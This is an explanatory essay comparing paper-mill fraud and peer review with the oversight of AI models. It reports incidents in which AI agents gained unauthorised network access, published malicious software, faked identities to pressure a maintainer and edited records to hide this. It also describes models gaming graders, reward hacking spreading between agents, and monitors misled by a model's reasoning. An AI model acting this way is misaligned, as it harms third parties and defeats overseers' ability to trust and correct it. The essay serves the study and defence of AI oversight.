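A single reviewer benefits a lot from the AI review. With three reviewers the benefit disappears, and with five the panel does worse than it would without AI. The example assumes that reviewers spend as long on the paper as they did before. If the AI review helped them use that time better, the gain could outweigh the loss. An editor could also keep the verdicts independent by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

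AI reviewers can be manipulated, too, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI reviews science*.

A checker is more likely to catch what the others miss if it uses different evidence. For AI outputs, one option is to examine the model's internal activity as well as its answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the company already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they could still be useful as an additional check. If a monitor missed half of the faults, independently of the two checkers in the first example, it would reduce the number that got through from 40 to 20.

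### Will better models be enough?

Ma, who first posted the argument in May 2026, doubts that better AI can restore the balance between writing papers and checking them, for two reasons. First, paper mills and careless authors don't have to use the most reliable models, and somebody will submit cheap, unreliable papers as long as journals reward papers that look plausible. Second, progress helps writers more than checkers. A better model lets one author produce many more papers, but someone has to apply a better checker to each paper separately, and Ma thinks complex checks are harder to run in parallel.

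The first reason is a strong argument against relying on better writing tools but a weaker one against better checkers, because a journal can run its checker on every submission, whichever model the author used. The second reason looks doubtful after the AAAI trial, in which one system reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in parallel. The reviews were imperfect, but the system could handle that many papers.

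Ma also cites 2024 research that found language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Both models and AI checkers have improved a great deal since then. In 2026, AI checkers found flaws in proof checkers that people had trusted for years. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours, whereas a careful human reading of a draft that long could take months.

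In mathematics, checking has become much easier along with writing, in large part because of AI. The improvement is harder to measure in other fields. An AI reviewer can compare a paper's claims with its tables much faster than a person can, but like a human reviewer, it cannot tell from the paper alone whether the experiment took place.

### Papers that are easier to check

Ma proposes that authors submit and publish a "blueprint" with each paper, showing which evidence supports each claim and what assumptions the argument needs. Authors usually know this already, but they write it up as continuous prose, so every reviewer has to work it out again.

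A blueprint is a diagram of linked statements, modelled on the plans mathematicians use to divide a long Lean proof into smaller parts. For a cancer study, one box might contain the claim that a drug shrinks tumours. A second would contain measurements from twenty mice, linked to the claim as support, and a third would state the assumption that researchers had assigned the mice to treatment at random. A reviewer who suspected that the untreated mice were older could attach that objection to the claim, and the author would have to answer it there.

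Different people or AI systems could check different parts, and simple software could flag any claim that the author marked as supported but didn't link to evidence. A person would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough. Ma has built a working prototype but has not yet tested whether blueprints save time or help reviewers find more errors.

Whether a blueprint saves time overall depends on how many people check the paper. If it takes an author six hours to prepare and saves each careful reader half an hour, it takes 12 such readers to recover the author's time. If the paper has only three reviewers, the blueprint would have to save each of them two hours. AI could do much of the preparation, which would make blueprints worthwhile for more papers.

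But Ma accepts that a fabricator could use AI to generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose. Requiring one would therefore do little to raise a paper mill's costs. A blueprint is still useful because the author has to state specific links between claims and evidence, so a contradiction that might be hard to notice across thirty pages becomes easier to find.

In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) propose recording the checks as well. Researchers already check each other's work when they test a step in a proof or run somebody's code, but they rarely publish what they find. Zong and Zhang would attach each check to the exact claim and version of the paper that it covered. Every record would state how deep the check went, from a short note on what the paper argues to an independent repeat of the experiment. This would keep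 ten people who had only skimmed a paper from seeming to outweigh one who had reproduced its results.

They expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes a much better checker, because someone has to take responsibility for what enters the scientific record. That is a reason for a person to sign off on important results, but not to repeat every check a computer can do well.

Zong and Zhang suggest using a score to decide what to check next. It multiplies several factors, including how uncertain a claim is, how much it matters and how little attention it has received, then divides by the expected cost of the check. The score also gives less weight to a checker who shares a laboratory, code or an AI model with earlier checkers, which is a sensible response to correlated error.

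Low costs could cancel out that penalty, though. Suppose a second run of the same AI model counts as only a tenth as independent as a human expert but costs a hundredth as much. All else being equal, the AI run would score ten times higher. The score also includes a factor for how much a further check would add, which should prevent this by falling close to zero once the model has examined the claim. To set that factor correctly, the organisers would have to measure how often a second run finds something the first missed.

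## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

A journal that receives a fabricated paper usually knows very little about who produced it, because a mill can spread its papers across many journals. A company that runs an AI model can keep a copy of everything the model writes, so checking the source is much easier for AI than for research papers. But a faulty model can do kinds of damage that a paper mill cannot.

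### What a developer can do that a journal cannot

Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they can record what those models do. Anthropic used such records in 2026, after four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in four incidents during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are step-by-step records of a model's work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

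People who investigate paper mills have to work from published papers, adverts and whatever records publishers release. But even a search of full records can miss things. Anthropic's first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

A developer can also rerun a model's work under changed conditions, while nobody can rerun a doctor's decision to buy a paper under a different promotion rule. Anthropic restarted its models partway through the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they acted differently. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. In the reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It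 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Developers can also require evidence that is easy to check. When a model reports that an experiment worked, the computer that ran it can supply the code, the data and a log of every command. Carlisle had to rely on spreadsheets that authors supplied and could have invented. A log that the model cannot edit is better evidence, but it shows only that a program ran. The data may still be wrong.

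A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. Anthropic tested monitors that check this reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a developer that finds a fault can change how it trains its models, whereas retracting a mill's paper does nothing to improve the next one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

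That is a large improvement, but 30 per cent is still worrying. Anthropic found no single cause for the original fault, so it cannot be sure which changes helped. The newer models also took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

All these advantages depend on the developer running the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot read that copy's records or force its users to install a repaired version.

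### Repeated faults and irreversible actions

Suppose a human adviser makes a particular serious mistake once in every 10,000 answers. At 20 answers a day, that is one mistake every 500 working days. A model with the same error rate that gives 100 million answers a day makes the mistake 10,000 times daily. Mills also repeat mistakes by reusing templates, but they need a customer for every paper. Repetition also helps overseers, because a fault that occurs thousands of times is easier to find, and a single repair may remove it everywhere.

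An AI agent can do harm as soon as it acts, whereas a fabricated paper usually does its harm gradually, as people read and cite it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, much as some authors have invented reviewers to deceive an editor.

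The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Three days is much less than the years journals typically take to retract a mill paper, but some actions cannot be undone. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, 15 systems installed the malicious package, and one of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Deleting the package would not have reversed the break-in. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on what the year's incidents had in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

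Developers also have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own models, as universities do when they investigate their own scientists. In its first report, in July, Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures and accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

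Anthropic attributes the earlier account to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published the correction itself. But outsiders could not have checked the first version without the transcripts. The company has since released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR access to records and staff, initially for eight weeks. Independence alone isn't enough, however. AISI does not sell AI models, but it had no monitoring designed to watch its own test as it ran.

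### Do models adapt to their checkers?

Mills change their methods because rejected papers earn them nothing. A model can change in a similar way without any motive, because training favours whatever tends to accompany a high score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulation in which each action had a quality and a second trait, but only quality affected the reward. Training made the second trait more common when it usually accompanied high quality, and rarer when it usually accompanied low quality.

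Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and 60 per cent of the long answers pass a test compared with 40 per cent of the short ones. If training reproduces answers in proportion to how often they pass, the share of long answers rises to 60 per cent after one round and 69 per cent after two, even though the test doesn't measure length. A habit that gets bad answers past the checker can spread in the same way.

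A model may also learn to work out what its checker rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 had learned to follow its grader, the automated process that scores answers during training. The study used versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Grader-following is hard to observe directly, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

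The researchers therefore created a conflict between the two. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented articles and memos in which a grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

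| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the grader supposedly wanted made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any invented documents, so the main effect was that the model became honest when it had learned that honesty would earn a reward. This is useful if graders reward honesty, but such a model might behave very differently when it expects no one to grade it.

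Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests. They checked their method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users. The o3 versions were intermediate versions of an older model, so these figures do not show how often current products side with a grader.

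This kind of adaptation may be hard to remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, warns that training against bad behaviour may teach a model only what earns a reward in that situation. It recommends testing for the problem during training as well as after release.

Journals can't stop a paper mill from learning from rejections, but AI developers can choose which verdicts a model is trained on. They can train it with one checker and keep another only for measurement. This protection weakens if they repeatedly choose whichever version of the model scores best on the second checker, because they are then also selecting for errors that the second checker misses.

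In another analysis of security tests, AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, but how often they did so showed no clear trend as capability increased. AISI thinks this is because training methods strongly affect how often a model cheats.

### Cheating spreads without a bargain

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments on agents that could see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to report any task they could not complete properly. Even so, 7 per cent of the agents cheated when working alone.

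Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a file of their teammates' code. The file labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents may have been more likely to cheat on some problems than others, but in a controlled experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the file still raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent.

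Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Other agents can still learn from rejected code how to pass the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

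The corrupt editors at *PLOS ONE* mostly sent their own papers to one another, so each could return a favour. Vaid's agents exchanged no favours or payments, and their weights did not change during the experiments. When the cheating agent also recommended its method in a team chat, the others cheated no more than before. An investigator looking for collusion might therefore find no suspicious messages or relationships, and would learn more by examining which files the agents could read.

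These agents were writing code, and the AI reviewer remained strict, so the experiments do not show that AI judges would start approving each other's mistakes. But AI judges that can all read earlier verdicts might have a similar weakness, and someone should test this before treating their agreement as independent evidence.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Other models seemed to cheat less when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation. New agents given only the first agent's notes cheated on 39 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents with no earlier exposure.

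It is less clear how strongly cheating spreads outside experiments. In the AISI incident, one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents may come across such material mainly when they are already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the first agent may have helped the others cheat without being the reason they started.

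### What a random audit can find

A random audit examines a small sample of outputs thoroughly. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 outputs contain a serious fault. Auditors choose 2 per cent of the outputs at random and find 90 per cent of the faults in that sample. Their chance of catching any one faulty output is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 per cent. The chance that they miss all 100 is 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 16 per cent.

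They therefore have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. But on average they find only 1.8 of the 100, so about 98 faulty outputs still reach users. The audit is a poor filter but a fairly good test of the source, and the same 200 checks work almost as well for a much larger number of outputs:

| Outputs | Share faulty | Audited | Faults found when audited | Chance of finding at least one | Faulty outputs that pass |
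|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 200 | 90% | 84% | About 98 |
| 10 million | 1% | 200 | 90% | 84% | About 99,998 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 90% | 17% | About 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 200 | 10% | 18% | Almost 100 |

If the 100 faulty outputs were papers from 100 unrelated authors, finding one would reveal almost nothing about the other 99. If they came from one model, the developer could search its records for similar cases and try to correct the cause. But a single finding should be investigated before anyone blames the model, because it may be a false alarm. If the auditors also wrongly faulted 2 per cent of the sound outputs, they would raise about two false alarms for every real fault they found.

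A simulation suggests that auditing a small share of papers can keep research quality from collapsing. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) modelled 100 competing laboratories. Those that put less effort into each study published more papers, including more false findings, and new laboratories tended to copy the most productive ones. Without audits, quality collapsed in 99.8 per cent of simulations. Auditing 1.94 per cent of papers prevented the collapse in 95 per cent of simulations.

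In Barnett and colleagues' simulations, audits worked because the audited laboratories, and others connected to them, then took more care. Auditing 1.35 per cent of papers prevented collapse in 71 per cent of simulations, but in only 0.4 per cent if the laboratories did not improve. Punishment mattered less, and the same level of auditing prevented collapse more often when no laboratories were shut down (90 per cent of simulations) than when those with error rates in the worst third were. Audits never prevented collapse when all the laboratories started out careless, so it is probably best to begin auditing before bad habits become common.

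Barnett and colleagues assumed that auditors could tell exactly how many of a laboratory's findings were false. Random mistakes by the auditors did little harm, but a fault that every auditor overlooks would do more. Some real-world evidence also supports audits. Glick, who has called for similar checks on research in general, reports that serious deficiencies in US clinical trials fell from 12 to 6 per cent between 1977, when the drug regulator began auditing data, and 1989. Without a comparison group, other changes may account for some of the improvement.

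### What overseers can do

Organisations can choose to use only as much AI work as they can check properly. If a team can carefully review 80 code changes a week and its agents produce 400, then judging by the overload models of peer review, it would probably do better to choose 80 than to rush through them all. The team can also tell its agents to produce less, whereas journals can only limit submissions and hope authors comply. The case for a limit is weakest when mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse. A rough draft for personal use doesn't need the same check as software for a hospital. A company that insists on checking everything may also lose business to a less careful competitor.

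Requiring the underlying records has better support, because *Anaesthesia* found far more false data once it began routinely asking for patient data. For AI work, the records should be stored where the model cannot change them. When people questioned the malicious code in the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Requiring records helps only if they are harder to fake than results and somebody examines them. With millions of transcripts, other models will do most of that checking, and they may share the first model's blind spots.

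Multiple checkers should therefore work from different evidence where possible, and each should give its verdict before seeing the others', so that they stay independent. Vaid recommends that hidden tests and warnings from honest agents both come before the system labels any work as accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had accepted. Removing rejected cheats from shared files also seems sensible, although Vaid did not test it.

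It is hard to know how independent two checkers are. An organisation can plant known faults and count how often both checkers miss the same ones, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Outside investigators usually depend on the developer for access, and if that access is voluntary, a developer with something to hide can refuse it.

Random audits should include tasks that seem safe, since checking only suspicious work will miss faults that nobody expects. Auditors should also sample finished work, so that a model has no special test to recognise. If the developer simply trains the model to satisfy the auditors, the model may learn to avoid whatever they notice. It would be safer to look for the cause of a fault, repair it and test the result with new auditors and different tasks. All this works only if the auditors can recognise the fault. In the earlier example, auditors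 who noticed only 10 per cent of faults would probably find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model was sound.

Actions that cannot be undone need a check before they happen. The maintainer's refusal stopped the worst attempt in the AISI incident, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. Automatic blocks can also help. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, and that the automatic safeguards in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main ones. Those results come from incidents the company already knew about, so they do not show how well the blocks would handle a new kind of attack.

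Someone also has to decide in advance which actions need approval. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but sending a private document to a stranger is not. Publishing a software package may be routine or disastrous, depending on its contents. If an agent asks for approval too often, people are likely to start approving requests without reading them, so that list of actions has to be short enough for the available staff to check each request properly.
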